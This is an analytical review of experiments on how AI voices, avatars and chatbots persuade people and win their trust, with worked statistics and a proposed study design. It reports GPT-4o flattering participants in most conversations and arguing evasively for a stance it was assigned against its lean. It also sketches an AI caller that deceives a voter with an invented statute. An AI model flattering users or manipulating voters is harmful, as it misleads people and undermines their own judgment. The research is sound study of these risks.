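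A comparison on real loans weakly supports this guess. AI Directory's *Study finds AI debt collection callers persuade less than humans* summarizes a working paper on overdue consumer loans. AI callers could understand borrowers and answer their questions, but they collected less money than human callers and may have harmed longer-term repayment. The summary gives no figures. Debt collection is also an unusual kind of persuasion, because many borrowers already accept that they owe the money. Human collectors may succeed by embarrassing them or getting them to promise to pay, and a promise to a machine may be easier to break.

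### One AI voice against another

The phone experiment in *The Sound of Persuasion* instead used AI to separate the effect of a voice's gender from the effect of how the speaker argues. Much of the earlier research had found that women are, on average, less persuasive than men about politics. Listeners might take a woman's voice less seriously, particularly on subjects they associate with men, or women and men might argue in different ways. Even trained actors struggle to isolate the effect of voice in a live conversation because they can't keep their speaking style constant, but an AI can work from the same instructions in either voice.

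The political scientist Ethan Busby and his colleagues recruited about 4,300 US adults in May and June 2025. According to Dolan, participants first answered three questions about government spending on national defense and the same three about spending on aid to the poor: whether it does more harm or good, whether it should go up or down, and whether it makes democracy stronger. The team combined the three answers into one score per issue, then randomly assigned half the participants to discuss defense and half to discuss aid.

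The calls lasted two to three minutes, according to the Russian newspaper Век's *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026). The system was a cascade with GPT-4o as its language model, and it used 14 synthetic voices with a range of accents. The caller asked what the person thought, then gave several arguments for the opposite view. Participants knew in advance that they would talk to an AI, but the caller didn't mention it. If the AI spoke for half the time, it would have said only 150 to 225 words, about the length of GPT-4o's static message in the text experiments.

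On average, people moved toward the caller's side. Век doesn't report by how much, and by its account every participant received a call, so there was no control group. That makes the shift hard to interpret, because some of it would probably have happened without the calls. People's answers vary a little from one survey to the next, and someone who gives an unusually extreme answer the first time tends to give a milder one the second time, an effect called regression to the mean. Because the AI always argued against a person's starting view, this drift toward the middle would look like persuasion.

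Busby's team could estimate the drift without making more calls by asking participants about both issues again afterwards. Everyone had rated both issues beforehand, so the people who had discussed defense could serve as a control group for aid, and vice versa.

Regression to the mean doesn't affect the comparison between voices, because it would be the same on average for people who heard a male-sounding voice and people who heard a female-sounding one. The researchers found no overall difference in how persuasive the two voices were. If we assume a typical standard deviation of 20 points on a 0 to 100 scale, the margin of error with about 2,150 people per voice would be about 1.2 points either way. The experiment could therefore have missed a small difference, but probably not a large one.

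The result can reflect the AI's arguments as well as the sound of its voice, because GPT-4o composed its replies during the call. If people spoke more freely or argued harder with one kind of voice, those arguments may have changed in response. This total effect is useful to a campaign choosing a voice, but a theory about pitch would be better tested with recordings that are identical except for pitch.

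The researchers did find that female-sounding voices were less persuasive when they argued for positions that clash with gender stereotypes. Their abstract calls these penalties important, while Век describes them as small and says they come from an exploratory analysis that needs further testing. The more cautious description seems right. The voices argued for four positions (more or less spending on each issue). If participants were divided evenly among them, each comparison between voices would involve about 1,075 people, and the margin of error would double to about 2.4 points. Checking several positions also makes it more likely that a difference will appear by chance.

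People changed their views more after discussing defense than after discussing aid, and women changed theirs more than men did. The researchers assigned the topic at random but had no control group, so the difference could mean that the arguments about defense were better or that people's answers about defense were less stable. They could not assign gender, so women's larger shift may reflect another difference between the men and women in the sample.

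If the best voice depends on what it is arguing for, a persuader gains little by searching for one that everybody likes. In *The AI Voice Assortment Problem*, Jia, Hu and colleagues (2025) similarly draw on a field experiment with a persuasive voice chatbot to argue that firms should match the voice to the social setting in which people will hear it.

A persuader could also match its voice to the listener's. People find voices similar to their own more persuasive, according to research described in the University of Cincinnati's *AI can clone your voice. Why that's powerful — and dangerous* (2026) and in Nautilus' *The Dangers of AI Voice Clones*. An AI caller could take a sample of a voter's voice from her first answer and blend a little of it into its own. During testing, GPT-4o occasionally imitated the user's voice by accident. OpenAI responded by limiting the model to preset voices and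 adding software that ends the conversation if the voice strays from them. The research on similar voices appeared in a marketing journal, and the effect may not carry over from selling products to arguing about politics.

### Spoken conversation against no conversation

*The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) asked 616 UK adults whether feminism had gone too far, from 0 (not far enough) to 10 (too far). The control group recorded a short statement of their own views. This was a good choice because people can change their minds just by putting an opinion into words, and the control group also put theirs into words.

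The others talked for about ten minutes to one of three versions of GPT-4o. One was told to maintain that feminism had not gone far enough, another was told to maintain that it had gone too far, and the third had no assigned stance. The researchers told the model to hold its stance if it was tenable, but did not tell it to persuade anyone. People could interrupt the AI, but the system was still a cascade. The 95% confidence intervals below are calculated from the study's standard errors.

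| GPT-4o's assigned stance | Shift compared with control (0 to 10 scale) | Equivalent on a 0 to 100 scale | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not far enough" | −0.96 | 9.6 points toward "not far enough" | 6.5 to 12.7 |
| None | −0.37 | 3.7 points toward "not far enough" | 1.0 to 6.4 |
| "Too far" | +0.38 | 3.8 points toward "too far" | 1.4 to 6.2 |

These effects are clear, even though nobody had given GPT-4o a side to argue. They are also the best evidence so far that a spoken conversation with an AI can change political opinions, since the experiment had a control group and a reasonable sample. A voice assistant with a slight political lean could therefore influence its users without anyone running a campaign, though Kalla's eight-week experiment suggests that the effect would be small if the subject rarely came up.

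Frantzi and colleagues think that GPT-4o argued more persuasively for "not far enough" because this stance matched its own leanings. The transcripts, which the researchers classified using Gemini 2.5 Pro, partly support this explanation. According to these classifications, GPT-4o introduced new evidence in 98% of conversations when it argued that feminism had not gone far enough and in 88% when it argued the opposite. When arguing the opposite, it also changed the subject far more often (in 55% of conversations, compared with 21% to 27% in the other groups). In those conversations, it engaged with people's reasons only 24.5% of the time when they disagreed with it, compared with 91.7% when they agreed.

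The opinion data fit a simpler explanation equally well. GPT-4o may have moved people toward "not far enough" whatever its instructions, with each assigned stance adding an effect of about the same size. Compared with the conversation without an assigned stance, telling it to hold "not far enough" moved people a further 0.59 points in that direction, and telling it to hold "too far" moved them 0.75 points in the other. The difference between these effects could easily be due to chance. If this explanation is right, GPT-4o's evasive arguments for "too far" did not measurably reduce its persuasiveness. Repeating the experiment on topics where the model leans the other way, or not at all, would help to separate the two explanations. It would also address a possibility the researchers raise, that widely accepted arguments for "too far" are harder to find.

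Participants may also have been reluctant to sound hostile to women's equality after ten minutes of polite conversation about it. The control group doesn't rule this out, because its participants recorded statements that nobody answered. The researchers asked for opinions immediately after the conversation and never again, so the study can't show whether the change lasted. GPT-4o has since been retired.

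The conversations also confirm that speech leaves less room for facts. They averaged about 1,310 words across both speakers, which the unrestricted text AI in the debater study would have written in four or five replies. GPT-4o's voice still moved people by nearly ten points in one direction, so a conversation doesn't need to contain a lot of information to be persuasive. This doesn't refute the earlier finding that more facts persuade more, because Frantzi and colleagues recorded only whether a conversation contained evidence, not how much.

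### Flattery and the feeling of being persuaded

Frantzi and colleagues looked for sycophancy, which they define as reinforcing a person's opinion while avoiding any real challenge to it. A model can do this by agreeing outright or by softening its objections until they no longer challenge the opinion. GPT-4o was sycophantic in 98% of conversations where it had no assigned stance and in 87% of those where it had one.

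Participants whose conversations were sycophantic enjoyed them more, felt that the AI's views were closer to their own and rated it as more persuasive, but sycophancy was not associated with how much their opinions changed. Participants also rated the AI as about equally persuasive whichever stance it took, even though the actual shifts in opinion were very different. Such ratings are evidently a poor measure of how much an AI changes people's opinions, so a developer who used them to check a voice assistant for undue influence could fail to detect it.

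The evidence that flattery doesn't persuade is weaker than it looks. The estimated association with opinion was −0.05 on the 0 to 10 scale, with a standard error of 0.25, so the confidence interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.4. On a 0 to 100 scale, that could be a shift of several points in either direction. The estimate is imprecise because only about 40 of the 452 conversations contained no flattery. Flattery also wasn't randomly assigned. GPT-4o may have flattered some kinds of people more than others, and those people may have been easier or harder to persuade.

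The classification also used transcripts, so it covers flattering words but not a flattering tone. To test flattery properly, researchers would have to instruct the AI to flatter some people and not others, then repeat the test using the same words and varying only the warmth of the voice.

### Belief change from turn to turn

Having people rate a claim throughout a conversation, rather than only before and after it, shows when they change their minds. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026), US participants rated a claim such as "social media are making people stupid" from 0 to 100, then rated it again after every message from GPT-5. GPT-5 argued for the claim if a participant's first rating was 50 or below, and against it if the rating was higher.

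Most participants typed, but one group of 24 spoke to GPT-5 through a cascade. Each conversation had four turns and audio clips were limited to 30 seconds, so the AI had at most two minutes to make its case. The group moved toward the AI's side significantly more than a control group that discussed something unrelated, such as whether dogs are better than cats (p = 0.002).

This is useful confirmation with a newer model than GPT-4o, but it adds little else. Twenty-four people are too few to measure the size of an effect well, and the published totals seem to leave only nine in the control group. Participants could also read the transcript on the screen while they listened, which a voter on the phone could not do.

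The turn-by-turn ratings come mainly from typed conversations. In 84 conversations, people fell into two groups of similar size. One barely moved, ending about 4 points closer to the AI's position. The other ended about 44 points closer, after a large early jump and a partial return. Averages like those in the table above may hide a similar split, with many people unaffected and a few changing their minds almost completely. If phone calls follow the same pattern, an AI caller that sways a voter will probably do so in its first few replies, and a longer call could undo some of the effect. However, being asked for a rating after every message may have affected people's answers, for instance by encouraging them to stay consistent.

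### What is missing without a text group

Each of these experiments compares the AI's listeners with somebody, and that choice determines what the result means.

| Study | Who the AI's listeners were compared with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| *GPT-4o System Card* | People who heard or talked to a human | How the AI ranks against those particular humans |
| *The Sound of Persuasion* | People who heard an AI voice of the other gender | What the voice's apparent gender adds |
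| Frantzi and colleagues | People who recorded their own views | Everything the conversation did, including its arguments and its voice |
| Moore and colleagues | People who discussed an unrelated topic | What relevant arguments add, in speech with a transcript |

None of these experiments isolates what speech adds to text. GPT-4o's spoken replies moved opinion by 9.6 points in one of Frantzi's groups, but the same replies shown as text might have had a smaller or larger effect.

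A text experiment from another study can't supply the missing number, because the other differences between studies are too large. In Frantzi's experiment, reversing the stance changed the effect from 9.6 points to 3.8, even though the voice and the model stayed the same. If voice added two or three points, nobody could detect it among differences that large. Moore's study has a text group that discussed the same kinds of claims, but the researchers recruited some of their groups at different times and warn against comparing them closely.

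The designs are better suited to finding out which features of a voice matter. Busby's team changed the apparent gender of the voice and kept the prompt the same. Researchers could test pace, warmth or accent in the same way, without a text group. But they can't yet conclude much about the newest systems from these studies, because the only speech-to-speech model in the table is GPT-4o as it was in 2024. The other three studies used cascades, so the AI argued without hearing whether the person sounded bored, angry or half convinced.

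As in the text experiments, the participants had agreed to take part. Kalla argues that survey experiments overstate the danger of chatbots because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. An AI phone caller has a slight advantage because it can start an argument unprompted, but the voter can hang up.

Frantzi's study could easily have included a text group. GPT-4o wrote every reply before the speech model read it aloud, so the researchers could have shown some participants the written replies instead. But with another group of about 150 people and standard errors like those in the study, they would have had a good chance of detecting a gap between voice and text only if it was at least about 4 points.

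## Text, voice and video compared directly

Frantzi and colleagues point out that few experiments directly compare AI persuasion by voice and by text. Most of those experiments measured shopping choices, attitudes to brands or people's feelings about themselves. For political opinions, the best guide is still research on messages from human speakers.

### Human speakers on tape, on video and in print

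In *Communication Modality as a Determinant of Message Persuasiveness and Message Comprehensibility*, Shelly Chaiken and Alice Eagly (1976) gave people an easy or a difficult version of the same argument in writing, on audiotape or on videotape. The difficult version was most persuasive in writing, where people also understood it best. The easy version was most persuasive on video and least persuasive in writing. Writing probably worked best for the difficult version because only readers could go back over a hard sentence, though a listener on a call with an AI can ask it to repeat itself.

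In *Communication Modality as a Determinant of Persuasion* (1983), Chaiken and Eagly varied how likable the speaker was. Likable speakers were more persuasive in audio or video than in writing, while unlikable speakers were more persuasive in writing. A voice or face seems to draw attention to the speaker. This should help AI callers, because developers can choose likable voices for them. But chatbots persuade best with fact-heavy arguments, which people may follow better in writing.

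*The (Minimal) Persuasive Advantage of Political Video over Text* (Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues, 2021) tested 72 persuasive clips on 7,609 Americans. For each message, people watched the video, read a detailed transcript or saw neither. They were more likely to believe an event had happened if they watched the video than if they read the transcript, but video had a much smaller advantage in changing their attitudes and intentions.

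Video can increase belief in an event much more than it changes opinion. In an invented example, a voter would lower her rating of a candidate by 10 points out of 100 if she were certain he had insulted farmers. A transcript leaves her 60% sure and a video 75% sure, so her rating falls by about 6 points with the transcript and 7.5 with the video. The video makes her 15 percentage points more certain but lowers her rating by only 1.5 points more. If she cares little about farmers and certainty would lower her rating by only 2 points, the difference shrinks to 0.3 points. If the message is instead an argument that a tax is unfair, it doesn't depend on whether an event happened, so seeing someone make the argument is not evidence for it.

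A deepfake is meant to convince people that an event happened, whereas an AI caller mostly offers arguments. Video should therefore help a deepfake more than it helps an AI caller, if viewers don't notice that the deepfake is fake.

Sympathetic listening may not help much either. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a recent study in which skilled, nonjudgmental listening did not make video conversations more persuasive. This is evidence against the idea that an AI caller gains much by saying "mhmm" while the voter talks.

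### Shopping assistants that type or talk

In a marketing study, *Examining the persuasiveness of text and voice agents* (Voorveld, Panteli and colleagues, 2025), 212 people interacted with an agent that recommended a camera by text, in a standard synthetic voice, or in a voice with more natural prosody. The more natural voice adapted its prosody to what the user already knew, much as people normally stress the part of a sentence that is new to the listener. For example, a salesperson might tell a customer who has asked for something cheap that a camera is cheap and also *waterproof*, stressing the last word.

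People who heard the improved voice had a better opinion of the brand than people who read text. They also found the agent more human-like and felt it had personalized its advice, and these two impressions statistically accounted for the difference. But the researchers could not assign the impressions at random, so people who already liked the brand may have rated the agent more generously.

Liking a brand more is also different from changing a belief about its product. Someone can come to like a camera maker without believing that its camera is waterproof.

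In contrast, *Is voice really persuasive?*, a preregistered experiment with 450 people, found that participants saw a text assistant as more human-like than a voice assistant, whether or not the voice assistant also displayed the conversation on screen. Participants who saw their assistant as more human-like tended to have a better opinion of the brand and a stronger intention to buy. Voice also took more mental effort to follow, which could make people more aware that the assistant was trying to persuade them.

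Both experiments link a human-like assistant to a better opinion of the brand. Their results differ on which assistant seems human, and the quality of the voices may well explain why. A stilted voice keeps reminding listeners that they are talking to a machine, while typed words look the same whether a person or a machine wrote them. Current voices are closer to the improved voice in the camera study, or better than it, so that study is probably the better guide to their effects. However, listening may still take more effort than reading, even with a better voice.

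The device can matter too. Voorveld and Araujo's *How Social Cues in Virtual Assistants Influence Concerns and Persuasion*, an older experiment with 180 people, found that people worried most about security when a spoken recommendation came from a smart speaker.

### A talking avatar against a chatbot

*Whale You Go Green?* (Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, 2026) came closer to testing persuasion. It randomly assigned 576 Americans to a text chatbot, one of four talking avatars or no conversation. The avatars were a beluga whale, the activist Greta Thunberg, the actor Emma Watson and an unnamed woman. The unnamed woman is the fairest comparison with the chatbot, because both had a neutral persona, parallel instructions and the same facts about packaging and plastic waste. Each conversation lasted at least five minutes.

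Before and after the conversation, participants chose between two equally priced products, one with less packaging, in each of four categories, such as shampoo and snacks. People who had talked to the unnamed woman chose an average of 0.40 more low-packaging products out of four than people who had used the chatbot (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.67). Their environmental attitudes differed much less, by 0.11 on a scale from 1 to 7, or 1.8 points on a 0 to 100 scale (interval −1.3 to 4.8).

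The shopping result may simply reflect how close the task was to what the conversation had been about. People who had just talked to a face may also have felt more pressure to follow its advice. The experiment is weak evidence that a voice and a face change what people do more than what they think, because nobody bought anything and neither the chatbot nor any avatar measurably changed how much people pledged to a climate cause. Hackenburg and colleagues did find in text that the best strategies for changing opinions differ from the best ones for getting people to act.

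The chatbot itself had no measurable effect. After adjustment for their earlier choices, its users chose almost exactly as many low-packaging products as people who had no conversation. This is surprising, because text chatbots changed people's minds considerably in the large political experiments. The instructions may explain the difference, since all the agents could bring up one comparison between refills and other packaging but otherwise gave figures only when asked. Text chatbots persuade best when they supply a lot of facts, so the avatar beat a chatbot that was restricted in doing this.

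The experiment also changed several things at once. The avatar had a face and a voice, and people spoke to it instead of typing. Its words may have differed from the chatbot's too, because an Anthropic model wrote the chatbot's replies while the voice company ElevenLabs provided the spoken sessions.

Trust doesn't seem to explain the avatars' advantage. The Thunberg avatar had the largest lead over the chatbot, at 0.60 products, but almost none of that lead was associated with how credible people found the avatar. When 287 participants returned about two months later, only those who had talked to the whale avatar still chose measurably more low-packaging products than the control group, and some of them had talked to it again in the meantime.

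In *Future You*, Albrecht, Yin and colleagues (2025) had people talk to an AI version of themselves, aged by 30 years. The AI replied in text, in a clone of the person's own voice with a still portrait, or in that voice with an animated face. A control group talked to an assistant with a neutral voice. All three versions made people feel more connected to their future selves than the control did, by 0.60 points for text, 0.76 for voice and 0.74 for the animated face. The three did not differ significantly from one another, and the researchers concluded that how compelling a conversation feels matters more than whether it takes place in text, voice or video.

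That conclusion is premature with only 23 people in each group. The table shows the smallest difference each experiment would have had an 80% chance of detecting, on a 0 to 100 scale with a standard deviation of 20 points. The figures are based on equal group sizes in the two marketing experiments and are not adjusted for people's starting opinions. The table includes the experiment by Moore and colleagues, whose GPT-5 persuader was more persuasive than the control conversations in both text and speech.

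| Experiment | Comparison | People per group | Smallest detectable gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Is voice really persuasive?* | Text and voice assistants | 150 | 6 |
| Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn | Text chatbot and talking avatar | 95 | 8 |
| Voorveld, Panteli and colleagues | Text and voice agents | 71 | 9 |
| Moore and colleagues | Text and speech with a transcript | 32 and 24 | 15 |
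| Albrecht and colleagues | Text, voice and avatar | 23 | 17 |

A text conversation with GPT-4o moved opinion by about 9 points in total. Even if adding a voice had made the conversation 50% more persuasive, any of these experiments could easily have missed the difference.

*Future You* also shows why the modalities are hard to compare. People who typed talked mostly about their careers, while those who spoke were more inclined to reflect on the meaning of their lives. Because the topic changed with the modality, a difference between the groups could come from either.

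### How many facts fit into a call

Two experiments give a rough idea of how much the slow pace of speech limits a persuader who relies on facts. The conversations in Frantzi and colleagues' experiment averaged 1,310 words in 10.37 minutes, or 126 words a minute for both speakers together. In Hackenburg and colleagues' comparison with debaters, the text AI wrote 294 words per reply. The median conversation had six turns and lasted 14 minutes, which gives 1,764 words, or 126 a minute, from the AI alone.

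If the spoken AI did half the talking, it said about 655 words at 63 a minute. On that assumption, the text AI wrote twice as many words per minute and 2.7 times as many in total. The text AI's true rate was probably higher, because the 14 minutes also covers conversations with human persuaders, who typed slowly.

When the researchers limited the text AI to short replies, it made fewer checkable claims but more per word. It made 12 claims in about 350 words, or one every 29 words, compared with about 37 in roughly 1,900 words, or one every 52, without the limit. A spoken AI that is equally concise could partly make up for delivering words more slowly.

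The next table estimates the effect of the remaining gap, assuming that the AI speaks 63 words a minute and loses 2.6 points each time its number of claims halves. That rate is implied by the experiment that limited the text AI.

| Length of call | Words from the AI | Claims | Loss compared with unrestricted text, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.4 minutes, wordy | 655 | 13 | 4.0 |
| 10.4 minutes, concise | 655 | 22 | 1.9 |
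| 14 minutes, wordy | 880 | 17 | 2.9 |
| 14 minutes, concise | 880 | 30 | 0.8 |

On these assumptions, the sound of a voice would have to add between 0.8 and 4 points to match text. The earlier estimate by Hackenburg and colleagues, 0.3 points per claim, would raise the loss to about 7 points for the wordy ten-minute call. That rate seems too high for conversations with this many claims, because cutting 25 of them reduced the text AI's effect by only 4.2 points, or 0.17 per claim.

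The calculation attributes the whole loss to missing claims, although the limited AI also replied more slowly. It also assumes that participants took in everything on the screen. They had time to read it all, since 1,764 words take a little over seven minutes at a typical silent reading speed of about 240 words a minute. But if they skimmed, text has less of an advantage than the table suggests.

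### Why voice might win anyway

Even with this arithmetic, voice could be more persuasive if people took in more of what they heard than of what they read, but the available evidence doesn't suggest that it holds their attention better. A voter can skip to the end of a long typed message, while a caller says every word, though the voter can also stop listening. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), a randomized trial, people disclosed more about themselves in text than in either of two voice modes, and the text conversations were generally more emotionally engaging. The trial was about extended chatbot use, not persuasion, so it is only indirect evidence.

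People may reveal more of their concerns to a persuader when they speak than when they type. Modi Jain and Wang (2026), in *Voice-based debate with an AI adversary is associated with increased divergent ideation*, analyzed 957 debates between university students and an AI. The spoken debates were wordier and more repetitive than the typed ones, but the students explored a wider range of ideas in them. In a persuasive phone call, a voter who raises five concerns instead of two gives the caller more chances to find the one that matters to her, but the repetition would take up time that the caller could have spent on facts.

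Voice might also leave people less opportunity to check claims or think of objections, although *Is voice really persuasive?* suggests that the effort of listening can put people on their guard. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that a text AI's long, rapid messages, too, left people less chance to argue back than the slower messages of human persuaders. Opinions that people form without much scrutiny tend to fade sooner, but in that study the AI's effect faded no faster than the human persuaders' did. If voice works by preventing scrutiny, its effect should fade faster than that of text, which a follow-up survey could test.

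The strongest argument for voice is that it can reach people who would never read the text. Some have poor eyesight or find reading difficult, and many others delete long messages from campaigns. Suppose that 10% of the people a campaign contacts have a typed conversation that moves them by 9 points, while 20% stay on a call that moves them by 6. The average effect across everyone contacted is 0.9 points for text and 1.2 for voice, so the campaign should choose voice even though it persuades each participant less. These figures are invented, but Hackenburg and colleagues note that exposure to digital content tends to vary much more than its persuasiveness. Experiments that pay everyone to take part can't detect voice's advantage in reach.

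### What a clean test would look like

A clean test would change how the AI's words reach people and keep everything else as similar as possible. It would need four groups.

| Group | What people get | Length and pace of the AI's replies |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | Persuasive conversation, replies spoken | About 55 words at speaking pace |
| Matched text | Persuasive conversation, replies on screen | About 55 words, appearing at speaking pace |
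| Unrestricted text | Persuasive conversation, replies on screen | As long and fast as the model likes |
| Control | Conversation about an unrelated topic, half spoken and half on screen | About 55 words at speaking pace |

Comparing voice with text matched for speed and length measures the effect of sound, while comparing matched text with unrestricted text measures the effect of speed and length. A campaign choosing between a caller and a chatbot would care most about how voice compares with unrestricted text, because that comparison includes both effects.

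All participants should speak to the AI through a microphone, including those who read its replies. Otherwise the voice group would probably say more than those who typed, and the AI would have more to respond to. The same language model should write every reply from a fixed list of arguments on each issue, and a speech model should read the replies aloud to the voice group. Several voices would be better than one, in case people find one unusually pleasant or irritating. A fifth group could also see an animated face. Because this system is a cascade, researchers would need a separate experiment to find out what a speech-to-speech model gains from hearing people's tone.

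Matching length is harder than it sounds, because models follow instructions about word counts only loosely. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited their AI, they solved this by adjusting the target every day:

new target = (desired average − share of sample collected × average so far) ÷ (1 − share of sample collected)

If the desired average is 55 words and the first 40% of the sample averaged 65, the new target for the remaining 60% is (55 − 0.4 × 65) ÷ 0.6, or about 48 words.

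Researchers should ask participants separately how human the AI seemed, how much they trusted it, what they now think about the issue and whether they believe specific claims the AI made. They should also give participants a real action to take, such as signing a petition. The analysis has to include everyone assigned to each group, even those who left early. If more people quit voice conversations than text ones, counting only those who finish would compare unusually willing listeners with ordinary readers.

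Detecting a difference of one point takes a large sample. For an 80% chance of finding it, each group needs

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² ÷ δ²

people, where σ is the standard deviation of their opinions and δ is the difference to detect. With σ = 20 and δ = 1, that is about 6,300 people per group.

Adjusting for people's starting opinions can reduce the required sample, but the size of the reduction varies between experiments. Kalla's test of a single, openly persuasive text conversation had 1,406 people and a standard error of 0.027 standard deviations. Without adjustment, two equal groups totaling 1,406 people would have a standard error of about 0.053. Halving the standard error cuts the required sample to a quarter, or about 1,600 per group. Adjustment helped less in the debater study. Even after adjustment, the confidence interval for the gap between the limited AI and the coached debaters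 was 3.3 points wide, with 1,396 conversations in one group and 1,081 in the other. That implies a remaining standard deviation of about 21 points and a required sample of about 6,700 per group.

Planning for the larger number would be safer. Three persuasion groups of 6,700 and a control group of 2,000 come to about 22,000 people, less than a third of the number in the largest text study. At the £12 an hour that Hackenburg and colleagues paid, a 20-minute session costs £4 per person, or about £88,000 in total. If the measured difference between voice and matched text were zero, the confidence interval would run from about −0.7 to 0.7 points, which would be good evidence that the sound of a voice adds very little.

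A follow-up after a month could show whether spoken persuasion lasts, but probably not whether a small advantage over text lasts. If a one-point advantage shrank at the same rate as GPT-4o's effect in text, about 0.4 points would remain. Detecting that would take roughly 42,000 people in each group, about six times as many as detecting the one-point advantage, even if nobody dropped out.

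## Trust and attachment when the machine sounds human

A voice might change minds indirectly, by making people trust the machine that uses it. The proposed explanation is that people apply social habits to machines, so they give a warm voice some of the goodwill they would give a warm person. That goodwill makes them less suspicious and so less likely to check what they hear. In the running example, the voter hears a friendly caller cite an invented statute, feels no need to look it up, and stays home in November.

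Each link could fail on its own. She might thank the caller but still doubt it, or trust it but look up the statute out of habit. Researchers have tested the links separately, mostly using text, and the evidence is much better for the social habits than for the drop in checking.

### Social habits toward machines

Clifford Nass and colleagues proposed in 1994 that "computers are social actors." As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes the idea, people tend to apply ordinary social rules to computers even when they know the machine isn't a person. Later studies found that people were polite to computers and applied gender stereotypes to them.

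The habit persists with chatbots. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had people talk to an AI for a month, then let them choose whether to say goodbye to it. Saying goodbye took extra time, but 44% did it. The odds were about half as high among people who had talked to the AI only once, so good manners alone probably don't explain all the goodbyes. (The researchers didn't randomly assign people to one conversation or a month of them.)

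Manners are weak evidence of trust, though. A voter can say goodbye to a caller whose every word she disbelieves.

### Speech and the word "I" as cues to trust

Earlier experiments had found that people trusted a simulated self-driving car more when it had a name and a recorded human voice. Cohn and colleagues (2024), in *Believing Anthropomorphism*, tested whether speech also increases trust in a chatbot. They had 2,165 US adults ask a simulated language model 20 fixed questions about health, careers, medications, travel and cooking. Everyone read the same answers on the screen, but a randomly chosen group also heard a synthetic female voice read them aloud.

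People who heard the voice rated the system as more human-like and its answers as more accurate, although the answers were identical. The voice had no detectable effect on how trustworthy people found the system overall, how risky they thought it would be to rely on a wrong answer, or whether they said they would check the answers with other sources. With more than 2,000 people rating 20 answers each, the study would probably have detected a large effect on the intention to check.

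The researchers also varied whether answers began "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found." The word "I" didn't make the system seem more human, and it had no general effect on accuracy ratings. It made answers about medications seem more accurate and less risky, but had the opposite effect on answers about careers. The researchers speculate that "I" sounds like an expert when the topic is medications and like somebody's opinion when it is careers.

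People who found the system more human-like also rated it as more trustworthy, but this may be because some people give higher ratings to everything. If seeming human were a strong cause of trust, the voice should have raised trustworthiness ratings too, and it did not measurably do so. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026), which covers more than 2,000 interactions, reports that warmth and competence both predicted trust, but competence did not predict how human the model seemed. Competence can apparently increase trust in a machine without making it seem more human.

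The follow-up *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in 1,530 US adults. Adding speech again made the system seem more human and more accurate, and using "I" again had no general effect. Adults aged 18 to 26 trusted the system less than older people, but the researchers didn't find that the voice affected the generations differently. The two experiments are so similar that they may share participants, in which case the second isn't an independent replication.

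Both experiments added speech to text that people could read at the same time. The results therefore apply to chat apps that read their answers aloud, but it is less certain that they apply to phone calls.

### Conversational style and false information

Neither experiment tested whether speech makes falsehoods more believable. The closest evidence is about writing style. Liao and Sundar (2026), in *Chat but Verify*, told 477 people they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person submitted one question from a list and got an answer containing misinformation, such as a claim that ginger can work better than chemotherapy against cancer. The researchers randomly varied how conversational the chatbot was, but not its voice.

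People found the false information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational. Liao and Sundar trace this to what they call the negative machine heuristic, a quick assumption that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgments or detect emotions. The conversational version made people less likely to assume this, which fits the idea that a human manner lowers suspicion.

*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), the university's own account, gives the direction of the effect but not its size. "More credible" could still mean that most people disbelieved the claim about ginger. Because every answer contained misinformation, the experiment can't show whether a conversational style makes people worse at telling true from false or just makes them trust everything a little more.

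Liao and Sundar also randomly gave people one of four ways to check the answer:

- nothing at all
- a small icon warning that the information might be wrong
- a button they could click to see whether evidence supported the answer
- the same kind of button, which they had to click before continuing

The icon alone did not lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked a button. Nearly half clicked when the button was optional, but they may have had doubts already, so their lower trust can't be attributed to the button alone. The compulsory button avoids this problem because everyone shown it had to click.

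### Do warmth and trust stop people checking?

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 participants six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that answered three of them wrongly. About half the chatbots used a neutral style. The others gave the same answers in a warm style, with emojis and an opening "Amazing question!" Participants could look anything up, and a browser extension logged the pages they opened.

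Compared with a neutral chatbot, a warm one roughly doubled the odds that someone would agree with a wrong answer (odds ratio 2.05, 95% confidence interval 1.08 to 3.92). A person who would have agreed with the neutral chatbot's wrong answers half the time would agree with the warm one's about 67% of the time. Warmth increased agreement with correct answers by almost as much (odds ratio 1.93), though this result narrowly missed statistical significance. Yazan and colleagues treat the effect on wrong answers as a hidden influence on overreliance, but the simpler reading is that people agree more with a warm chatbot whether it is right or wrong. Warmth had no measurable effect on how many questions people got right.

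The warm style also had no detectable effect on checking, an effect the theory depends on. But the estimate is very imprecise. The odds of opening an ordinary website could have been anywhere from a tenth as high to three times as high with the warm chatbot as with the neutral one. The two styles also differed only modestly, with people rating the warm chatbot's warmth at 5.7 out of 7 and the neutral one's at 4.8.

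Checking seemed to depend much more on the person. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. People who generally trusted chatbots were much less likely to look elsewhere, but the researchers measured that trust after the task, so a good or bad experience with the chatbot may have affected their answers.

Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, surveyed 153 people, mostly students and frequent chatbot users, and found almost no correlation between trusting a chatbot's answers and double-checking them (0.01, confidence interval −0.15 to 0.17). When Pyae excluded five people who had given the same answer to every question, the correlation became −0.12 (−0.28 to 0.04). A few careless answers can evidently shift a result this small, and people may not remember accurately how often they check. Logged behavior is better evidence than self-reports,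 so trusting people probably do check less. It is much less clear that a few minutes of warmth from a chatbot can turn a habitual checker into someone who trusts it.

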